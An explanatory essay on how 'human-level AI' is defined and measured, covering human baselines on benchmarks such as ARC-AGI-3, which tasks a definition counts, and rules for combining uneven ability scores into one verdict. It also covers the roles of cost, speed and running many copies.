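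Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, because AI systems were then far below both standards. The choice of baseline matters far more near human level. If the second-best player finished a level in 20 actions and the median player in 30, an AI that took 30 would score 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

The new standard is still higher than the word "median" suggests, because it counts only players who completed the level. If 42% of players finish a game, the median finisher on its last level did better than about 79% of everyone who tried. When the number of finishers is even, the foundation uses the slower of the two middle players. The last level of five of the 25 public games had only two or three finishers, so the standard there is the second-best player, as it was before the change. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports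 that by September GPT-6 Astra had beaten the median finisher on 96% of levels.

The technical paper also records a "best first-run playthrough", which uses the fewest actions anyone took on each level, even if that was a different person each time. This is the best-person-in-every-field standard on a smaller scale, with levels in place of fields. The foundation reports it but doesn't use it for scoring.

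### How reliable human baselines are

ARC-AGI-3 has an unusually large and well-documented human study, while many benchmarks have none. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found a human baseline in 146 papers and none in 305. When there is a baseline, readers often can't tell whom it represents. Romero and colleagues cite an earlier review that found small samples, participants chosen because they were easiest to recruit, different sets of questions for people and models, and no estimates of uncertainty.

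In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 101 papers that introduced question-answering tests about images. Just over half reported no human baseline, and another 28% gave a human score but not the number of participants. Only one paper mentioned a time limit for the people it tested.

They then measured how much such details matter. In their main experiment, people answered 960 questions, each with two possible answers. When participants saw the image for less than a tenth of a second and the question only afterwards, they got 67% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81%. Of the 20 AI models that took the same test, 13 beat people under the first condition and six under the second. Someone could therefore report either 13 or six "superhuman" models, depending on which condition they chose.

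The second condition is the fairer comparison, since models also get the question. But its scores don't show the limit of human ability either. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published human score is 99%. Kang and colleagues' participants reached only 61%, where guessing would give 50%. They couldn't zoom in, and some of the details may have been too small to see on their screens. A poor baseline can understate human ability, so models appear to pass people before they actually do.

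Low effort has the same effect. In Kang and colleagues' online study, 84 of the 100 participants passed all eight attention checks. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI designs research experiments, did much more to get people's best work. It recruited 24 experts with directly relevant research experience and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours studying the field before they started. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

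If the baseline is the best human attempt, it rises with the number of people who try. The better of two randomly chosen experts is, on average, at about the 67th percentile of all such experts, and the best of ten is at about the 91st. The same AI could therefore beat the expert baseline in a study with two experts per task and fall short of it in a study with ten, even if the two groups of experts were equally skilled on average.

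These differences are easy to miss when results appear side by side. *VISTA* (2026), which tests AI on visual games and puzzles, uses three different human comparisons. For ARC-AGI-3, it uses members of the public in San Francisco. For a second set of games, it uses the median score of people drawn from a group of 106 recruited online. For a third test, it uses 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree.

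Better reporting would solve part of the problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks developers who compare AI with people to state how many people took part, what their qualifications were and how they were recruited. It also asks them to describe the testing conditions and any important differences from the AI's test. If developers have no human comparison, it asks them to explain why.

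Romero and colleagues want to go further and use the world's population as the reference. Nobody can test a representative sample of humanity on every benchmark, so they use language models to estimate the world's results from those of the people who took each test. To check the method, they had models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. The predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests, and by 12 to 16 on an international school test, where the content and the countries varied more. The worldwide estimates are probably even less reliable, because they extend to people unlike anyone in the samples and can't be checked against a true figure.

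Even a perfect estimate could mislead, because much of the world's population doesn't know English and many people never finished school. A model could beat most of humanity at an algebra problem written in English without being better at reasoning than the people it beat. Burnell and colleagues reduce this effect by requiring a secondary education, but this excludes a large share of the world's adults.

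## Which tasks have to be matched

An ordinary adult can wait tables, comfort a friend and learn a new card game in an evening. Whether an AI has to do these things to reach human level depends on which tasks the definition counts. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, notes that similar-looking definitions of AGI often disagree about this. Some count all tasks, and others only cognitive ones. Some focus on doing valuable work, and others on learning as efficiently as people do.

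### Everything a person can do

The broadest task set is everything a person can do, including plumbing, proving theorems and bringing up children. With a set this broad, a single task that machines can't match can delay the milestone. AI Impacts uses waiters as an example. Suppose machines can do everything a waiter does, but a few customers still want a human. AI then can't fully compete for the job, so on a strict reading it isn't human-level. AI Impacts thinks this sets the bar too high, because the tastes of a few customers would make little difference.

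The surveys of AI researchers avoid the problem by telling respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human. That instruction works for waiters if customers just like having a person around, but it is harder to apply to therapy. A patient grieving for a parent may want a therapist who has also lost one. This preference could be a matter of taste, like the restaurant customer's, or the therapist's own loss could be part of what makes them good at the job.

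This task set also leads to an odd result for machines that are very able but incomplete. A model that proves theorems no mathematician could prove, but can't load a dishwasher, is classed as not human-level, just like a pocket calculator.

### Cognitive tasks only

Many definitions leave out physical work. Toner quotes one from Google DeepMind, which requires AI to be at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and a stricter one from the company's head, Demis Hassabis, which requires all the cognitive capabilities people have. Leaving out physical work makes sense for predicting when AI could do mathematics or write software, but less sense for forecasting effects on jobs, since nurses, cooks and electricians work with their hands.

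It isn't always clear which tasks are cognitive. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) pointed out that the program couldn't recognize a chess piece, much less pick one up. Recognizing a piece is a cognitive task. Picking one up takes a hand, but also judgment about where the piece is and how to grip it.

Driving involves physical control of a car, but doing it well is largely a matter of noticing things and predicting what other people will do, so it is unclear whether a definition of human-level AI limited to cognitive tasks should include it. If driving is included, a language model that can't drive has a gap in its cognitive abilities. Classifying it as a physical task would exclude the driving done by Waymo's driverless taxis, one of the most impressive things machines do.

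### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This includes physical jobs but excludes anything people do unpaid, such as looking after their own children.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the charter leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. In an economy with 60 cleaners who earn $20,000 a year and 40 engineers who earn $100,000, an AI that outperforms only the engineers would cover 40% of the workers but 77% of the pay. It would therefore outperform people at most economically valuable work if work is measured by pay, but not if it is measured by number of workers.

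Such details could have legal consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI required an expert panel to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. OpenAI has not always kept to the charter's wording. Toner quotes another of its definitions, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor value. *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restates the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone but doesn't define AGI.

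An economic standard must also specify how good the work has to be. AI Impacts imagines a hairdressing AI that is cheap but slightly worse than a human hairdresser. If slightly worse work never counts, AI could put everyone out of a job without reaching human level. But if it counts whenever customers prefer it, many machines already meet the standard, including some that nobody considers human-level. People who want music at a party, for example, usually play recordings through a loudspeaker instead of hiring a band.

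A machine's price doesn't show whether it is human-level. AI Impacts points out that companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, and in that sense a microscope might be "super-human". A microscope shows people things they can't see unaided, but it has no goals and can't do a biologist's job. A machine can therefore be worth as much as a person without having any of the traits that make human-level AI interesting, such as agency or a tendency to put people out of work.

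The charter's definition excludes the microscope, which is neither autonomous nor useful for most work. But because the definition refers to "systems" in the plural, thousands of specialized programs might together qualify as artificial general intelligence, even though each does only one job and cannot learn another.

### How the work itself changes

Whether a machine meets the definition in OpenAI's charter depends on which year's work the definition refers to. In 1800 most American workers farmed. Fewer than 2% do today, and machines do most of what farmers then did by hand. If the definition referred to the work of 1800, driverless tractors and milking robots would go a long way toward meeting it.

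Machines also lower the price of the work they take over, so that work makes up a smaller share of the economy's value. Before electronic computers, organizations employed many people, known as computers, to do arithmetic. Few people would now list addition as economically valuable work that AI has yet to master.

A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each year machines overtake people at a tenth of the paid work people are then doing, drawn evenly from old and new kinds of work, and that everyone affected moves to work machines can't yet do. After seven years, machines outperform people at 52% of the work people did in the starting year, so they meet the charter's definition if it is applied to that year's work. But they have never outperformed people at more than a tenth of the work people were doing at the time.

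The computer scientist Elaine Rich described AI as an effort to get computers to do the things that people, "at the moment", do better. Under this definition, a task drops out of the field once people no longer do it better than computers. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) observes that this makes the meaning of AI depend on the date.

Some reports describe work changing in this way. Dan Shipper writes in *After Automation* that the company Every has automated everything it can, yet its team of almost 30 seems to have more to do than ever. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that people will increasingly set direction, make tradeoffs and apply judgment. Neither is strong evidence, because Every is one small company and OpenAI has an interest in telling people that its products will leave them plenty to do.

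A forecaster can stop the drift by fixing the list of tasks, for example as "the economically valuable work of 2018", much as statisticians track inflation by pricing the same basket of goods each year. But a fixed list eventually includes obsolete work. The drift also matters less if AI improves quickly. AI's success rate on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index rose steeply in little more than a year, a period in which few people change occupations.

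### The ability to learn new tasks

Another way to avoid a list of tasks that becomes outdated is to require the ability to learn. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills, rather than skill itself. ARC Prize's definition of AGI applies this idea to every skill a human can acquire.

Chollet distrusts skill as a measure because developers can produce it by building knowledge of a task into a system or by giving the system enormous amounts of practice. At the extreme, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and look up the closest match whenever it had to play. With enough entries it could play superbly but would be useless at any other game.

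A less extreme case is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release.

In simplified form, Chollet's measure divides how much a system had to generalize to learn a task by the prior knowledge and experience it used, then averages the results over a range of tasks. These are tasks that people can do, since Chollet regards human intelligence as specialized too. A program that only looks up stored answers scores close to zero because it generalizes very little and needs a vast amount of experience.

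This definition covers tasks that nobody has invented yet, so it doesn't go out of date when work changes. But it ignores what a system can already do. It would therefore include an AI that knew nothing but could learn anything as fast as a person, and exclude one that outperformed every living professional but needed a thousand times as much practice to do so.

It is also unclear what counts as learning and when to start counting experience. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) raises the question of whether a model has learned a task if it only picked it up from its prompt. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize. If only experience within the game counts, Astra learned faster than people.

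The result may look different if training counts too. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire internet. But the people who played ARC's games had decades of experience, and whatever evolution built into their brains. Chollet's measure accounts for prior knowledge and experience, whereas ARC-AGI-3 limits the knowledge its games require and then counts only moves.

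### Whether skeptics move the goalposts

Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, quotes a 1979 prediction by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, in which case it might get bored and want to talk about poetry. Hofstadter changed his mind after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* quotes him as saying. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He now thought music and literature were different because they require a soul.

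Critics call this kind of reversal moving the goalposts. No machine can ever succeed if every test stops counting as soon as a machine passes it. The historian Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a computer did something like play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". The Scientific American article argues that most people in 1995 would have said today's AI had humanlike intelligence, yet GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test in 2025 barely made the news.

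The reply is that chess was only a proxy for general intelligence. Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn. The same inference fails for a machine that came to play well in another way. Once a program could play at the highest level, Hofstadter had to conclude either that it had general intelligence or that chess didn't require it. Davis notes that Deep Blue couldn't answer the question "What is checkmate?", so Hofstadter was right to conclude that chess didn't require general intelligence.

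McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was too narrow to be intelligent, but he rejected the popular argument that it merely searched through millions of moves "blindly". Each neuron in a brain also performs tiny operations that show no intelligence on their own, so the argument applies equally to people and isn't a reason to rank a machine below them.

Calling a model narrow is much less convincing when it can do mathematics, translate and write software. Skeptics can still argue that it has each skill only because developers trained it on that kind of task, and they can sometimes check whether this is so. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version of its puzzles, the model used the puzzles' standard number code for colors, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The model had probably seen many such puzzles in training.

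People who believe AI has reached human level can change the standard too, by lowering it. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machine and human after each advance, whereas the leading AI companies now try to erase it. More testing won't necessarily settle such disputes. In 2023, Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says that people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

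In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 uses a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos to tell an honest revision from an evasion. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth kept adding smaller circles to their model to fit the movements of the planets, but the additions predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, later astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune. By analogy, an honest skeptic says what ability is missing and builds a test that AI might pass, while an evasive one only explains why the latest success doesn't count.

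gus1365199 holds up the ARC tests as an example of honest revision, in a post from when models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Since then Astra has passed, and ARC Prize has responded well in several ways. It had said in advance that a system would beat the test by matching human efficiency on games it had never seen. It reported plainly that Astra had done so, and admitted that it had expected efficiency to remain a dividing line between people and AI. Nor is its interest in how a model gets its score an afterthought. Chollet told the Dwarkesh Podcast, before any model did well on the first ARC test, that a high score reached by training on millions of similar puzzles would still be memorization.

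But ARC Prize had also written that "we can declare the arrival of AGI" once an artificial system matches the learning efficiency of humans. Astra did so by the test's measure, yet ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The foundation says that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals, and that it warned at launch that a top score wouldn't be proof. These points are reasonable, but ARC Prize also calls the gap it measures "definitionally a moving target". It is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself, which go well beyond what it asked of the public in San Francisco. Although it has defined a pass for each test, it hasn't settled what result would persuade it that AGI has arrived.

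Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, came closer to doing that. They proposed ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence that an AI is general. AGI Society reports that Marcus pointed to the same ten tasks in response when Nvidia's chief executive announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

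## How uneven abilities are combined into one verdict

Under Marcus and Brundage's rule, an AI must pass eight tasks out of ten, so it can fail two completely, and it gets no extra credit for doing the other eight better than any person. The surveys of AI researchers are stricter and require machines to outperform people at every task, while Morris and colleagues' levels require a given standard of performance at most tasks. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, the same system can pass under one reasonable rule and fail under another.

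### Why the first human-level AI would be superhuman

The strictest rule requires an AI to at least match people at every skill. AI Impacts pointed out in 2014 that the first AI to meet this rule would be superhuman overall, unless machines reached human level at all the skills at about the same time. By the time machines match people at the last skill, they have usually gone well beyond people at the skills they matched earlier, so the first AI to qualify would be about equal to people at one skill, better at many others and worse at none.

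A made-up example shows how much the rule for combining abilities matters. Suppose AI has three abilities, at 4, 1 and 0.25 times human level, and each doubles every year.

- If AI must be at least human at everything, the weakest ability decides. It needs two doublings, so AI becomes human-level in two years, with its abilities at 16, 4 and 1.
- If the median ability must be human, AI is human-level today.
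- If AI must be human on average, it already is. The average is 1.75 today and passed 1 about ten months ago, when the abilities stood at roughly 2.3, 0.57 and 0.14.

Almost three years separate the earliest date from the latest, although everyone agrees about what the AI can do.

The argument holds even without steady doubling. If the two stronger abilities stopped improving today, the first human-level AI would still be at 4, 1 and 1. But the argument requires AI to keep the abilities it has gained. It usually does, although GPT-6.2 Sol was worse than its predecessor at questions about existing code. The argument also requires room above human level. Many adults spell almost perfectly, so a machine can't spell much better than they do.

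Figures like 4 and 0.25 make sense only if all the abilities share a scale, and they rarely do. Writing speed has a natural zero, so we can say that Claude Fable 5.2 writes almost 60 times as fast as a good typist. Chess ratings don't, so the ratio of two ratings doesn't show how much better one player is. The best programs' rating of 3,500 is only 1.2 times the highest a person has reached, yet a player that far behind would lose nearly every game.

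The first two rules in the example depend only on whether each ability is above or below human level, so changing the scale doesn't change their verdicts. The average does depend on the scale. Measured in doublings above or below human level, the same three abilities score 2, 0 and −2. Their average is then 0, which means AI reaches human level today instead of ten months ago.

AI Impacts considered a looser standard, "competitive with a human", under which superhuman talents could make up for missing skills. It kept its stricter standard because the looser one was hard to define meaningfully. Researchers have since tried to define a similar standard by scoring each ability and adding up the scores.

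### A score out of 100

The best-known attempt is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which requires an AGI to at least match a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental abilities. The paper divides these into ten, based on a theory that underlies most modern intelligence tests, and gives each ability up to 10 points. Those points are split among smaller parts of the ability. Mathematics, for example, has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. The paper describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model by hand, but two graders may disagree.

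| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
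| Long-term memory storage | Retaining what it has just experienced | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The total more than doubled in two years, but both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. Tasks for this ability include summarizing the end of a novel the user shared the day before and formatting a balance sheet by a rule agreed earlier in the week.

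In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so newer models have no official score. Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that gives each model a single score and includes 2026 models. GPT-4 scores about 126, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162. But no value on the index represents human level, so it can show how much models have improved but not how far they remain from human level.

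Models from late 2026 would surely beat GPT-5's total, since they are far better at reading screens and solving unfamiliar puzzles. Storage would be the hard part to grade, because GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search them later, and a model with good notes could probably summarize a novel it read the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", where a strength in one ability compensates for a weakness in another. One of their examples is using a very long context window in place of lasting memory. They expect this to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. An AI with full marks in the other nine abilities would score 90% without credit for its notes and could reach 100% with it.

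### Why 100% requires every ability

Each ability can earn at most 10 points. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a model that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in that ability. Performance above the human bar earns no extra points, so it can't make up for a shortfall in another ability, and a model needs full marks in all ten to reach 100%.

Defining AGI as a score of 100% amounts to the all-abilities rule, because an average of capped scores reaches 100% only when every ability does. In the three-ability example, with each ability capped at 1, the average is 0.75 today and 0.83 in a year. It reaches 1 in two years, when AI meets the all-abilities rule. AI Impacts' argument also applies, so the first AI to score 100% will be far above people in mathematics and in whatever else it mastered early. The total won't show this, because with the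 cap, abilities of 16, 4 and 1 earn the same total as 1, 1 and 1.

A pass mark below 100% lets an AI pass with some weaknesses, and the mark limits how severe they can be. At 90%, an AI can score zero in one ability if it is perfect in the rest. At 95%, it needs at least 5 points out of 10 in every ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

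Adam Khoja, a coauthor of the paper, used the higher mark in a forecast. In Khoja and Hiscott's *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), he gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The article argues that ordinary research and engineering can probably close every gap except storage, which needs a breakthrough.

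Two months later, *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gave an 80% chance that an AI will score at least 8 out of 10 for storage by the end of 2028. Together, the two forecasts imply at least a 30% chance that, by then, AI will have largely solved storage but no public model will score above 95%. Part of that chance may reflect the delay before a model is released publicly, but the rest means that one of the supposedly easier gaps could be the last to close.

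The equal weights are also a choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the psychological theory is independent of AI but the weights and the pass mark are not, and argues that anyone who uses them should disclose that they are discretionary. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 52% if storage counted double, and rise to 63% if storage were left out. These changes are modest because a plain average limits how far any one ability can move the total.

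### Averages that penalize weak abilities

That insensitivity is what Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to. A plain average lets an AI look general while it fails completely at something essential. Fourati's alternative uses the generalized mean, a formula that covers a whole family of averages. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

*M* = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

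The exponent *p* controls how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones.

- At *p* = 1 the formula gives the plain average.
- At *p* = 0 it would require dividing by zero, so the geometric mean takes its place: multiply the *n* scores together and take the *n*th root.
- At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher on low scores.
- As *p* falls further, the result approaches the weakest score.

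In the three-ability example, the plain average is 1.75, the geometric mean is 1, the harmonic mean is 0.57 and the weakest ability scores 0.25. By the harmonic mean, the AI would reach human level in about ten months, later than by the median but sooner than by the all-abilities rule.

Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. The table shows the results of applying several rules to the ten scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

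| Combination rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 27% | 57% |
| Median ability | 25% | 50% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Weakest ability | 0% | 0% |
| Abilities with full marks | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The geometric mean is zero for both models because any product that includes a zero is zero. Fourati reports 16% for GPT-5, but only because the calculation replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, one millionth of full marks. A floor of one thousandth would have given about 31%. The final measure is less sensitive to this choice and would be about 22% with no floor at all. (Fourati started from an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58%.)

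The measure is very sensitive to the difference between a zero and a low score. Fourati considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that scores 3 out of 10 for storage and is otherwise identical. Its plain average is only 3 points higher, at 61%, but its score on Fourati's measure works out to about 55%, more than double GPT-5's. A single point for storage would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to about 49%. The strict averages therefore depend most on a score that nobody has measured precisely, since graders assign whole points by judgment and Hendrycks and colleagues describe current models' storage as "near 0%".

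Combined scores also depend on how finely abilities are divided. Psychologists used to treat long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which models how AI use could change human thinking, groups the two together again and counts them as part of a person's accumulated knowledge. It reports that this grouping materially affects its comparison of machines with people. If the two were averaged into a single memory score, GPT-5 would have nine ability scores, none of them zero. Its plain average would rise only from 57% to 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%.

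Finer divisions lower the scores. When Fourati applies geometric means inside each of the ten abilities, GPT-5's score for auditory processing drops from 60% to nearly zero. GPT-5 had full marks for recognizing speech and most of the marks for its own voice, but none for rhythm, musical judgment or telling speech sounds apart. Fourati concludes that the original scores were inflated. A better conclusion is that the geometric mean is too strict within a single ability, since a model that transcribes speech well can process sound, as can the many people who can't keep a beat.

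Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24% is closer to its ARC-AGI-2 results, which were between 10% and 18% depending on the version, than its plain average is. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its 6% on a set of hard reasoning problems. This is weak evidence, because the score on a hard test depends on how hard its designers made it. The match may also no longer hold. GPT-6 Astra has nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, the next test in the series, but its weights still don't change with use. If its storage score is still zero, it can't score above about 38% on Fourati's measure, however good it is at everything else.

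### Whether one gap should sink the total

An AI that scores 100% in nine abilities and zero in memory storage gets 90% on a plain average, about 38% on Fourati's measure and zero on a geometric mean. The argument for the lower scores is that abilities depend on each other. For example, a researcher who forgot every experiment overnight would get little done, even if they reasoned brilliantly each day. Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link", and Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose worst parts limit its power.

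The case for the high figure is that people with one severe gap are still generally intelligent. A deaf person would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but few people would call their intelligence narrow. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, but still scored above average on intelligence tests. He could reason and hold a conversation, yet he depended on care from others for the rest of his life. The plain average is a better measure of his intelligence than the strict rules, which better reflect how well he could have held a job.

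How much a missing ability matters depends on how many abilities each job requires. Suppose every job requires three of the ten abilities, and every combination of three is equally common. An AI that has nine abilities and lacks the tenth can do 70% of the jobs, while an AI that has only five can do 8%. The plain average would score these systems at 90% and 50%, which overstates the share of jobs they can do. The all-abilities rule would fail both, even though the first can do far more of the jobs. The plain average would be exactly right if each job required only one ability, and the all-abilities rule would be right if every job required all ten.

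Models in 2026 have done well at some work that needs little lasting memory. A proof can take weeks, but the argument so far is on the page, and a computer can check each step. An office assistant has to remember what a client disliked last spring and which colleague prefers a phone call. AI's lack of lasting memory is therefore a good reason to doubt that it can replace the assistant, but not that it can do mathematics. Burnell and colleagues publish a profile of ten percentiles with no total, which leaves readers to decide which gaps matter for their purpose.

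### How people would do under the same rules

One of the profiles that Burnell and colleagues describe is of an AI that scores above the human median in all ten faculties. This standard is stricter than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would meet it, the same as the chance of tossing ten heads in a row.

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so more people beat the median on all ten faculties than would if the abilities were independent. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, 1 person in 11 does so. Each of a person's ten scores can be written as the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that faculty, all drawn independently from the same normal distribution centered on zero. The median score is then zero, so a person beats the median on everything when all ten specific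 parts are greater than the negative of the shared part. That negative has the same distribution as the specific parts, so each of the eleven numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, and the chance that it is the smallest is 1 in 11.

So ten out of eleven people would fall short of "at least median at everything". The rule gets harder to meet as the list of abilities grows. With 20 faculties and the same correlation, 1 person in 21 would pass. Another of Burnell and colleagues' profiles is an AI at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, a level that about 1 person in 100,000 would reach.

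Burnell and colleagues say that an AI above the median in every faculty can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the human sample, which is true of each faculty taken separately. But by the same calculation, only 1 person in 11 is below the median in every faculty, so if an AI were exactly at the median in all of them, 10 people in 11 would still beat it in at least one.

A perfect score on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues is even harder to reach. They want to measure abilities that educated people often have, without combining all those people's knowledge into one imaginary superhuman. But their sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the solution of an equation containing an integral. Few adults can answer all three, though plenty can answer one. They acknowledge that 100% represents someone who has mastered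 everything on the test, rather than a typical college graduate.

It would be fairer to score people and AI by the same rule. If typical graduates scored a total of 80% on the ten abilities, an AI would match them at 80% and be well above them at 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues give no total for real people, so the actual human-level score is not yet known.

The weakest-ability rule can also be made fairer by comparing an AI's worst ability with a typical person's worst ability. If ten abilities correlate with one another at 0.5, a typical person's worst is at about the 14th percentile. An AI would be as well-rounded as an ordinary person once its worst ability reached that level, long before it reached the median on everything. A model that retains nothing between sessions would still fail, because hardly any healthy adult is that forgetful.

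## Speed, cost, copies and tools

Suppose an AI drafts contracts as well as a competent lawyer. Law firms would keep hiring lawyers if each draft cost $1 million in computing, but they might need very few of them if each cost a dollar and took a minute. A test that grades only the finished contracts would give the AI the same score in both cases.

Speed and the number of copies can mostly be ignored when comparing people. One paralegal may work twice as fast as another, but not a thousand times as fast, and no firm can hire ten thousand copies of the same paralegal. Machines can differ from people by factors this large, in either direction.

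### Human-level at any cost or at human cost

AI Impacts distinguishes between human-level AI at any cost and human-level AI at human cost. The first meaning suits questions for which one machine is enough, such as how the public would react to it. The second suits forecasts of employment and economic growth, because replacing workers takes millions of systems that employers can afford. It also suits forecasts in which AI companies speed up their own research by using AI systems as researchers, because the companies have to pay for those systems.

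The two milestones could be close together or many years apart. AI Impacts noted that few applications cost more than about ten times as much to run as a person, which suggests a short gap. But it warned that an early human-level AI might be much more expensive and much slower. If the first one cost $10 billion a year and a worker cost $100,000, the AI's price would have to fall by a factor of 100,000 to match the worker's. That would take about 17 years if the price halved every year, and five years if it fell tenfold every year.

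The cost of running the same model can also vary widely. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 at two levels of computing, one using 172 times as much as the other. A score from the more expensive setting is evidence of what a model can do regardless of cost, but weak evidence of whether anyone would pay to use it that way.

### What a thousand copies can do

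A developer that has trained one human-level AI can run as many copies as it has chips for. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies that each work as well as a person and 20 times as fast. Running 24 hours a day, each copy does 480 hours of human work daily, as much as 60 people working eight-hour days. The 1,000 copies supply as many hours of work as 60,000 people, or 84,000 if the people take weekends off.

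Running more copies of a system increases finished work less than proportionally, partly because many steps have to follow one another. In the *ARC-AGI-3* games, for example, the board changes only when the player moves, and the player needs to see the result before choosing the next move. A thousand copies can play a thousand games at once, but they can't finish one game sooner by dividing up its moves. Running the system faster does help with this kind of work.

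Working faster and without breaks doesn't shorten the time spent waiting. A biology project might take a person a year, with nine months of thinking and writing and three months of waiting for cells to grow. An AI that worked 20 times as fast and never stopped would finish the nine months' work 60 times as fast, in under five days, but the cells would still take three months to grow. The whole project would go less than four times as fast. More copies of the AI could run more experiments at the same time, but only if someone built the laboratories.

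Copies of a model also tend to share mistakes. If eleven people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 92% of the time. Eleven copies that all err on the same questions are right 70% of the time, no better than one copy. Real copies are probably somewhere in between, since a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

Working longer doesn't help an AI that is pursuing a bad idea, either. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents worked as independent researchers for six days, with budgets of $3,000. They could review literature, write code and run experiments, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and their papers received scores of "reject" and "strong reject". A thousand more agents with the same weakness would mostly have produced more weak papers.

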